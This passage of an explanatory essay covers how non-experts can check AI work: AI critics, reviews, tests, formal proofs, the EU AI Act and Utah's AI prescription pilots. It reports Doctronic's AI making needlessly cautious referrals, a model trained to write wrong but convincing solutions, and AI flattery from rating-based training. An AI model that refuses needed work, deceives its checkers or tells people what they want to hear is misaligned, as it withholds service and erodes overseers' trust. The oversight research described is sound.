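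Pooling several critics is cheap, since GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, but someone has to read their comments. GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, so a non-expert would have to sort through about 50 comments per paper from that critic alone. Many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors may have been sound comments on the original papers, but Litvak didn't check how many were false.

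A larger study of medical notes suggests why omissions are difficult. Some doctors use AI to turn a recorded consultation into a written note, which a second AI then checks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such checkers on pairs of notes that differed by one error. The checkers scored 79% to 94% at telling the flawed note from the sound one when the error was an addition or a change, but 50% to 63% when it was an omission, with 50% equal to chance. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several checks mostly changed how readily the checkers flagged notes, and did little to help them tell flawed notes from sound ones.

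Changing the task helped more. The AI first listed every fact established in the consultation, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this procedure caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%. Both missed most of the notes with omissions. They were about equally good at telling incomplete notes from complete ones (d′ was about 1.2 for both), so the second caught more mainly because it flagged notes more readily.

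People may be able to fill this gap. In an earlier experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. An office could give the manager a list of costs, such as rent, that every analysis should include, and have the critic check the calculations.

### Whether AI reviews surpass those of paid experts

AI critics can write better reviews than specialists even when they miss whole classes of error. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on draft papers. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% had rated the service's review of their paper as high or very high in quality. GPT-5.5 judged which review of each paper was better, without knowing who had written it, and former journal editors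 judged a sample. The AI's reviews were rated much better on every criterion. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviewers'.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is less one-sided. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, a 2026 paper on finance and accounting, reports that authors and committee members at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, rated AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, while people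 averaged about nine, so the AIs may have raised their score by leaving out weaker points.

The two studies had different results on how often AI reviewers make mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers raised more incorrect points than the best human reviewer, whereas King and Worthington found far fewer incorrect claims in the AI's reviews. King and Worthington used a newer model, which could explain part of the difference. They also compared it with all of the service's reviewers, not just the best one for each paper.

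King and Worthington's result gives an office good reason to use an AI critic, and perhaps to prefer one to a hired specialist. But they compared whole reviews of papers with no known set of errors, so their result doesn't show how many errors the critic would catch. They also didn't measure whether the AI's advice led to better papers. The human reviewers were asked to help authors improve their drafts, not to decide whether the work was fit to use. An author who knows the subject can also ignore a bad suggestion more easily than a non-expert can.

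### Choosing between an AI author and an AI critic

When an AI writes the analyses and another criticises them, the manager no longer has to search for errors, but must decide whom to believe when the two disagree. If the manager sends out everything the critic doesn't flag, then:

- catch rate = critic's catch rate × share of sound flags the manager upholds
- false-rejection rate = critic's false-rejection rate × share of false flags the manager upholds

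Suppose the AI assistant gets 90 of 100 analyses right, and the critic flags a serious problem in 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. The manager then sees 7 correct flags and 9 false ones. The assistant redoes every analysis whose flag the manager upholds and gets 60% of them right.

| What the manager does | Errors caught, per 100 | Correct work rejected, per 100 | Change in accuracy, in points |
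|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds every flag | 7.0 | 9.0 | +0.6 |
| Tosses a coin over each flag | 3.5 | 4.5 | +0.3 |
| Upholds 80% of sound flags and 30% of false ones | 5.6 | 2.7 | +2.3 |
| Upholds 50% of sound flags and 80% of false ones | 3.5 | 7.2 | −0.8 |

With an AI this good, the manager's review without the critic lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Accepting every flag the critic raises would therefore be better than relying on the manager's own judgment, even though more than half of the flags are false. The manager can do better still only by telling sound flags from false ones. The last row shows what could happen if false flags were more convincing, perhaps because more of them concerned mathematics.

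The critic experiments described here measured what the critics wrote, but didn't test how non-experts used it. The closest evidence on that question comes from the debate experiment, whose judges were right about half the time when two AIs disagreed. Office disputes may be easier to judge, because a manager can open the spreadsheet and check the disputed cell, while the debate judges had only the two sides' accounts.

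A second AI critic can break a tie, but its agreement is weaker evidence than a second person's. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers raised the same points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. AI reviewers may agree because the point is obvious or because they share a misunderstanding. Using a critic from a different developer than the model that wrote the work is a sensible precaution. In Tanveer's small experiment, a reviewer from another model family rejected far less correct work than a model reviewing its own work.

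An analysis is also less likely to be wrong if the critic doesn't flag it. In the example, the critic leaves 84 analyses unflagged, of which 3 are wrong, an error rate of 3.6% instead of 10%. If the manager has spare time, looking for missing items in these analyses is a better use of it than repeating the critic's calculations.

### Telling whether the help works

An office can test any of these methods with seeded items. It should decide at random which items the manager reviews with help, and compare the catch and false-rejection rates with and without it. It should also compare the final accuracy with that of simple deference. Each kind of help has its own warning sign:

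| Kind of help | What speaks for it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers | People reject less correct work, and do much better on some unfamiliar topics | The manager catches fewer errors than without help |
| Divided tasks | People did slightly better than Gemini alone | The AI fills in almost every part, and the manager rarely changes one |
| Online research | People moved towards wrong answers less than towards right ones | The manager becomes more confident in seeded wrong pieces after researching them |
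| Debate | It beat a single adviser who was wrong half the time | The verdict changes when the AIs swap speaking order or one writes at greater length |
| AI critics | The best found 71% to 81% of planted errors in two fields, and their reviews can surpass paid experts' | The manager upholds false flags as often as sound ones, or seeded omissions get through |

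## Asking for work in a form that non-experts can check

A reviewer can ask for work that is easier to check instead of getting help with checking it. If the AI supplies the lease clause behind each rent figure, for example, the manager can look the clause up. With only a total, the manager would have little choice but to rebuild the analysis. How far this approach can go depends on whether checking work is easier than doing it, which people have long disputed.

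### Is checking easier than doing?

In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly, even if finding them seems to take far longer. Most researchers believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the two primes from their product is practically impossible, but verifying a proposed answer takes a split second.

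A completed sudoku is an everyday example of work that non-experts can check. Every row, column and box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once, and the printed clues must be unchanged. Someone who could never have solved the puzzle can check this in a few minutes, catching every wrong solution and rejecting no correct ones.

With such a good check, even an unreliable AI is useful, because it can keep trying until an answer passes. An AI that is right 10% of the time would need ten attempts on average. But the check must let almost nothing wrong through:

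share of accepted work that is correct = a(1 − f) ÷ [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − c)]

If the check accepts every correct answer from this AI and catches 95% of the wrong ones, 31% of the accepted answers are still wrong.

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and lists five conditions that make training easier. A sudoku meets nearly all of them, and a business strategy hardly any:

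| Wei's condition | Completed sudoku | Business strategy |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | The rules settle it | Owners and staff may want different things |
| Checking is fast | Minutes by hand, an instant by computer | Results take years |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | The firm can follow only one |
| The check closely tracks quality | Exactly | Luck and competitors also affect the results |
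| Solutions are easy to rank | Only by counting broken rules | By profit, but only afterwards |

Wei says that checking work is sometimes harder than producing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. If Wei is right, neither the developers training an AI to write good strategies nor the manager reviewing them has a quick way to check them.

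John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects to using NP as a guide at all. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so it can't show that solutions are easy to verify in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops running. The task is trivial, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) names whether checking is generally easy as the main source of disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate a great deal of work to AI.

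The counterexample is weaker when the client can reject any program whose behaviour is hard to follow and ask for a simpler one. It is also usually easier to confirm a particular fault than to confirm that there are none. Breaking into a program proves that it has a security hole, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every possible attack. Even in sudoku, a completed grid shows that the puzzle has a solution but not that the solution is unique.

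Suppose the AI recommends closing ten shops and selling online. The manager can check the rent savings and may notice that one lease has six years left to run. But the manager can't confirm that no better plan exists, or that competitors won't respond by cutting prices. Wentworth's doubts therefore apply to the strategy as a whole, while some of its parts are almost as easy to check as a sudoku. Wei notes that writing an answer key or good test cases in advance can make checking even easier. The manager can similarly prepare by specifying the form in which the AI should deliver the work.

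### Quotations and calculations

The simplest request is for the AI to cite a source for each claim and quote the exact words that support it. The manager can then search the lease for the quoted sentence and see whether it gives the rent the AI used. A program can check that the quotation is genuine by matching it against the text.

The manager still has to trust that nothing elsewhere in the lease changes the meaning of the quoted passage. If page 3 sets the rent at £40,000 and an amendment on page 30 raises it to £52,000, an analysis that relies on page 3 can quote it accurately and still get the rent wrong. It helps to ask the AI for any passage that counts against its figure. The manager also needs to read the quotations, because their mere presence can persuade, as cited sources persuaded the physicians.

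For calculations, the manager can ask for the working spreadsheet or program as well as the results. Running it again will expose a total that the AI invented or miscopied, but will repeat any mistake in the method, such as leaving out the rent.

The manager can learn more by changing an input. If the manager raises the rent by £1,000 and the shop's profit stays the same, the rent isn't in the calculation. The manager needs to know how rent should affect profit, but not how to build the spreadsheet. The manager still has to trust that the inputs are accurate, and to trust anything they didn't think of changing.

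### Automated tests make both errors

An automated test is a check that a computer can run on its own, such as whether the rents in all 100 analyses add up to the firm's total rent bill. Like a human reviewer, a set of tests has a catch rate and a false-rejection rate.

AI developers know how hard it is to write good tests, because they use tests to grade coding models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code, then hidden tests check whether the change works. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, 93 software developers vetted the set, with three checking each problem. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors, and it now labels the whole set "Flawed".

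*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't, so they rejected many working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

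One problem was to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name appeared nowhere in the description. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail the tests.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. That is still about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate.

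OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a test whose expected answer is wrong. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so a function called "is not one of" should return "true", but the test expects "false".

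Flawed tests can still distinguish good work from bad better than many people can. The company Datacurve estimated that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. If these are shares of the wrong and the correct solutions, they give a d′ of about 2.1, twice that of reviewer A in the earlier example. An AI judged which solutions were correct, and Datacurve publishes a rival set of problems, so the figures call for some caution. Datacurve estimated the corresponding error rates for its own tests at 0.3% and 1.1%.

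Code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, to review 296 changes written by AI. Most had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. They didn't know which changes were written by AI. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, METR estimates that they would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected AI changes were just badly written, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program.

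The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work after comments, as a human programmer would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. Maintainers' decisions are also an imperfect standard, since they accepted only 68% of the human changes. If all the human changes deserved acceptance, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32% of them.

METR found much less evidence than OpenAI that the tests rejected good work. Maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only one of 27 problems. The most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have unfair tests. METR's sample was also small, so the true rate could be as high as 19%.

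In an office, the most useful tests are those the manager can state in plain language and an AI can turn into code. The manager should keep some of them hidden from the AI that does the work, since it could otherwise produce wrong work that passes. When work fails a test, someone still has to find out whether the work or the test is wrong, and that may take a specialist.

### Machine-checked proofs

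Unlike tests, which try a limited number of cases, a proof can cover all of them. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds, so a non-expert can run it and rely on the outcome without understanding the argument.

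Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much checking this can save. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days. Nobody has to read the proof's 13 million lines to know that it is correct. The theorem itself is short enough for a non-expert to follow. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

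Most statements about software are harder to judge. Suppose the office wants a program that divides a rent bill among departments, and the AI proves that no department ever pays more than the whole bill. A program that charges every department nothing also meets that condition. The proof is valid, but the office needed proof that the shares add up to the bill and follow the agreed formula.

Even specialists often get such statements wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a set of 161 programming tasks, each with a formal statement in Lean of what the program should do. They judged 80 of the statements arguably wrong, although the set's creators had accepted all of them.

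Much larger proofs about real software now exist. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes work with the company's partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Programmers normally test such libraries by fuzzing, or running them on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Claude's proofs covered every possible input up to a size limit. They are in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, and come to about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

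EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs apply to 239 small test programs built from the libraries. They show that these programs won't crash or misuse memory when given inputs under 64 MB and run on a mathematical model of a particular kind of chip and of Linux. An image library could meet that standard and still display the wrong picture, so a non-expert who reads "formally verified" as "free of bugs" would think the proofs cover much more than they do.

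In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) recommends replacing the phrase "formally verified software" with a statement of which properties someone has verified. Keles argues that the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker all need outside review, but the proofs don't. For new Lean proofs, a tool called comparator can confirm that the AI has proved the statement it was given and not an altered one, but it can't confirm that the original statement was the right one to prove.

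Bugs can also occur in software that the proof assumes is correct. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing a file-compression program that had been verified in Lean. According to the summary quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the program's own code but did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One could make the program stop responding, and nobody had written a requirement to rule that out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed was correct. Two bugs in 105 million runs is still an excellent result, and ordinary testing found them without a better proof.

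In November 2026, Anthropic published machine-checked results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One result was a new quantum attack on a certain kind of lattice. Lean, a proof checker, could confirm the mathematics, but people who relied on encryption also needed to know whether their data was safe.

Answering that question took a panel of cryptographers, some of whom had seen the results two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the number of steps in the attack, for a fixed number of lattice components, as roughly:

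n^O(log n)

Here n is the size of each component, and the O stands for an unspecified constant that multiplies the logarithm. The US standards use n = 256. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the attack would take 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, few enough to be alarming. If the constant were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, more than any computer could ever perform. The panel estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps even against the weakest versions of the standards, vastly more than the best earlier attacks would take.

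The panel also noted that the attack's advantage grows with n, whereas the standards become stronger by adding components while keeping n at 256. It expected the attack to improve but advised continuing the move to the new standards, because delay would leave people relying on older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. A non-expert who knew only that an AI had proved a new attack correct might well have delayed the move.

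Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) adds that the formal statements don't match every claim in the published papers, and links to Anthropic's list of the differences. Someone who understands both versions has to compare them.

Some work can't be checked with a proof because there is no suitable statement to prove. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state precisely what the engine should do, but whether the seat is good depends partly on demand and taste, and a business strategy is more like the seat.

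### Training models to write clearer work

Where proof isn't possible, developers might train models to explain their work in ways that make errors easier to see. In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first found that when training rewarded only correct answers, the model's solutions became harder to follow, and people checking them under time pressure made nearly twice as many mistakes.

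Kirchner and colleagues then trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept, a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept, and the smaller model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Over several rounds of training, people became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions, even though only the smaller model had served as a checker during training. However, the helpful model gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained solely to be correct.

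The experiment also showed how to make errors more convincing, because people became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions as training went on. An office can't tell from clear writing whether the developer has released the helpful kind of model, so it has to trust the developer. The method also relied on problems with known answers, so it is easiest to use where checking already takes little effort.

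*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution so that a weaker model can check it. An office can imitate this by asking for a second version of an analysis, written for checking, with one claim per line and the source beside it. The manager then has to make sure that the two versions agree.

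### When no form of work is checkable

To assess the strategy of closing shops and selling online, the manager may have to judge the adviser instead of the advice. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman examined how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when the novice can't follow their reasoning. He discusses five kinds of evidence. The experts' arguments and credentials are of limited use with AI, because a fluent argument can be wrong and an exam score may reveal little about skill at strategy. The other three are track record, interests and agreement with other experts.

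Track records are useful because a claim that only experts can assess when it is made can later become one that anybody can check. In Goldman's example, a novice can't check the astronomy behind a predicted eclipse, but can see whether it happens on the day. The manager could likewise compare an AI's past sales forecasts with actual sales.

Whole strategies produce too few results to judge an adviser by. If four of an adviser's last five strategies succeeded, the adviser's true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%, and some of the successes may have been luck. It is better to ask for predictions that can be checked within a few months, such as how many of a closed shop's customers will buy online. A good record on such predictions is only indirect evidence about the strategy, but it builds up much faster.

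A novice can also ask what each adviser stands to gain. A consultant who sells online shops has a reason to recommend one. An AI earns no commission, but training on people's ratings may have made it tell them what they want to hear. The manager can test for this by presenting the same plan in separate conversations, once as their own idea and once as a rival's. If the verdict changes, the AI is responding to the manager's apparent wishes.

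Agreement among experts is easy to overvalue. Goldman points out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's opinion if they would repeat it whether or not it was true. What matters is how much likelier the second adviser is to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong:

new odds that the first is right = old odds × (chance of agreement if the first is right ÷ chance of agreement if the first is wrong)

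Suppose two advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, agreement between them raises the chance that the first is right from 70% to 84%. If the second always copies the first, agreement leaves that chance at 70%. If the second copies half the time and judges independently otherwise, agreement raises it to 75%.

Two AIs trained on much the same material can behave similarly. A second opinion is therefore more useful from a person who knows the trade than from another AI, as long as the manager asks for it before showing that person what the first AI recommended.

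## Deciding when people must review, and revising the rule for each new model

An office that has tested its manager must still decide which analyses the manager has to approve and who is responsible for the rest. For some uses of AI, part of that decision is set by law.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what providers, the companies that develop these systems, must do. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

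- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse any output
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* page covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it is dangerous.

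These duties don't apply yet. Under the 2026 amendment, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

Neither article sets a catch rate or requires anyone to measure one. A manager with training, authority and support could satisfy the wording of Article 26 and still miss most errors. Awareness of automation bias doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors either. The experts who scored teaching videos knew that the AI could be wrong and still missed more than half of the planted errors. The Act also mentions too much trust but not too little, so a deployer could train its reviewers to be suspicious and never notice how much correct work they reject.

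The two articles generally don't require a person to approve every output, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. There, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work. If two reviewers with the manager's error rates judged each match independently, they would catch 75% of false matches, up from 50% with one reviewer, but would also block 36% of true ones, up from 20%. If the second reviewer always agreed with the first, the rates would stay at 50% and 20%.

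### Whether mandatory review protects anyone

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies have little basis in evidence, because most research suggests that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases. Requiring oversight anyway gives governments a false sense of security when they adopt algorithms. It also makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for any harm the algorithms cause, since a human reviewer was supposed to prevent it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a reviewer in this position, who takes the blame without having real control.

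Officials can cite human review as a reason to keep an AI system running, as they did in Utah. The company Doctronic runs a pilot there in which an AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot, and they refused. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that a physician was reviewing every decision, "ensuring the program is already operating safely at the standard of care". Review ensures this only if the physicians catch the AI's mistakes. To its credit, the state also required monthly reports and, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, started an independent review.

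Green's claim about what people can do is too broad for some kinds of error. The online workers who checked emissions figures caught most of the mistyped digits, but they missed most of the errors that required knowing the rules. His point about false security holds wherever nobody has measured the reviewer's accuracy. A law could address this problem by accepting human review as a safeguard only when the deployer can show how often the reviewer catches errors and how often they reject correct work.

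### What people provide besides catching errors

One argument for requiring human review is accountability. The American College of Physicians objected to letting an AI renew prescriptions without a physician reviewing each decision at the time and answering for it. It added that a routine request can give a physician the chance to notice that a patient's condition has worsened, which goes beyond checking whether the AI followed its guidelines.

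But someone can be accountable for work without approving every piece of it. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla Health (2026) bars Nolla, whose AI prescribes acne treatments, from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes. A company that has to pay for errors has a reason to find them by whatever method works best.

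People also need to be able to contest a decision. If an AI turns down a loan application, the applicant needs a person who can hear the objection and reverse the decision, but that person needn't have approved it beforehand. Review on request can work better than prior approval, because the applicant may supply a fact that the AI lacked, such as income missing from the form. Applicants can only object if they know an AI was involved, and Article 26 requires deployers to tell them when a high-risk system is used. Appeals don't catch wrong approvals, because people don't contest a loan they shouldn't have received.

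The strongest argument for review is that it can catch rare errors that do enormous damage. Suppose one analysis in 1,000 contains a mistake that would cost the firm £1 million, and each check costs £50, including the cost of false rejections. Checking 1,000 analyses costs £50,000, so it pays if the manager catches more than 5% of these mistakes. No office sees enough of them to learn from experience whether its manager catches that many, so it has to include some among its seeded items.

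### Choosing what to review

An office has roughly four options, and each tends to fail in its own way.

| Rule | What speaks for it | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every piece | It can stop an error before it does harm | Approvals take seconds, or the redone work is worse than the work the reviewer rejected |
| Approve only high-stakes or irreversible pieces | Reviewers spend their time where errors cost most | Serious errors turn up in work that the office had classed as routine |
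| Audit a random sample | It measures the quality of all the work at a cost the office can choose | Customers find errors before the audit does, or the sample is too small to reveal a change |
| Let the AI's work stand | It costs nothing and spoils no correct work | Complaints and corrections arrive late, and errors that nobody complains about stay hidden |

Accepting the AI's work without review is reasonable once the AI has passed the break-even point and its errors are easy to undo. Auditing a small sample of the work would let the office notice if that changed.

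Reviewing only the risky pieces works only if the system identifies them well. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. Physicians judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious, and they wanted more information before 9% of the recommended renewals. In every 100 requests, the AI made about nine needless referrals and recommended about six renewals that a physician would have delayed. According to TechTarget, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

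An office may have to check many answers before it has good grounds to let an AI's confidence decide which ones skip human review. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested rules that released an answer without human review if an AI verifier repeatedly gave it a high score. One rule released about 82% of the answers, but its 6.7% error rate exceeded the target. A rule that required repeated perfect scores met the target but released only 0.1% of the answers. The paper's own method uses expert evaluations to identify safe release rules. With 1,000 evaluations, it still sent every answer to a person in 27 of 30 trials. With 1,500, it met the target but released only about 6% of the answers on average.

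Sorting work by its consequences is simpler. The manager might have to approve anything that commits the firm to a lease or a payment above £10,000, however confident the AI is.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that human checks were still common among organisations using AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers surveyed people working on 86 deployed or pilot systems. Of the 31 who answered the question about this, 74%, or about 23, said their systems relied on human checks. That figure includes checks by experts during development, so it doesn't mean that people approved three-quarters of what agents produced. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the survey didn't measure how many errors the checks caught.

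Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combined several rules. An AI judge scored each output, experts reviewed the low-scoring ones, and people also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, nobody would have looked for mistakes that the judge had scored highly.

### What Utah's acne pilot can show

Utah's second prescription pilot moves from full approval to sampling in planned stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health's app began prescribing creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. It refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, as Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports. The ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) article gives the company's description of the stages:

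| Patients | Who reviews the prescriptions |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each one before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

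Suppose the reviewers find no errors at all. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of a clean record over n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record is about 3 ÷ n, which is 3% for 100 cases and 0.6% for 500. But a reviewer can't report an error that they would have missed, so the catch rate (c) belongs in the formula too:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × c)

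| Cases with no error found | If reviewers catch every error | If they catch 50% | If they catch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 6% |

If each physician in the opening stage independently caught half of the errors, the pair would catch 75%, and the limit after 100 clean cases would be 4%. Treating all 500 cases as one record also assumes that the AI stayed the same throughout. The plan for the renewal pilot includes more reviews, covering 250 patients in real time and 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A clean record over all 1,250 would lower the limit to about 0.24%, again only if the physicians caught every error.

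The acne pilot doesn't require physicians to agree with every prescription, though. If the state counts agreement once per prescription, the AI can advance with five disagreements in 100. An AI whose prescriptions physicians would dispute 10% of the time has a 6% chance of passing. One whose prescriptions they would dispute 5% of the time, right at the limit, has a 62% chance. The test is therefore good at stopping an AI that physicians often disagree with, but much less reliable in borderline cases.

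Agreement is also different from correctness. In the renewal pilot, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases and disagreed with the first physician's objection in more than half of them. The State of Utah reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Once agreement reaches that level, a disagreement may reflect only the physicians' different habits, so the agreement rate can't show whether the AI is better than they are.

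With the second physician's verdicts included, at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. According to the published account, only the renewals that the first physician objected to went to a second, so the second review could lower the error count but never raise it. If the first physician mistakenly approved a renewal, nobody checked it again. A fairer audit would also send a random sample of the approved renewals to a second physician.

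It helps to record how serious each disagreement is. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports that, after about three months, Doctronic had rated none of its disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk".

In the acne pilot's final stage, physicians see only part of the AI's work. If an audit covers a share s of the work and k pieces are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is:

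1 − (1 − s × c)ᵏ

If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 are wrong, a physician who checks 10% of them has a 65% chance of finding at least one error if they catch every error in the sample, and a 40% chance if they catch half. The number of cases checked matters more than the percentage. In a month with only 50 prescriptions, the physician would check five, and finding no errors in those five is compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. An audit rule should therefore set a minimum number of cases. Reviewing every side effect will uncover some harmful mistakes that the sample misses, but it won't uncover a prescription for a cream that has no effect.

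For acne, these numbers may be good enough, because a wrong cream rarely does much harm and a patient can stop using it. That low risk protects patients more than the 500 reviewed cases do. To show with 95% confidence that an AI makes a fatal mistake less than once in 10,000 prescriptions, the state would need about 30,000 cases with no fatal mistakes.

### When there is more work than people can review

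A rule that requires approval works only if reviewers have time to follow it. Naito expresses this as:

V × L ≤ C

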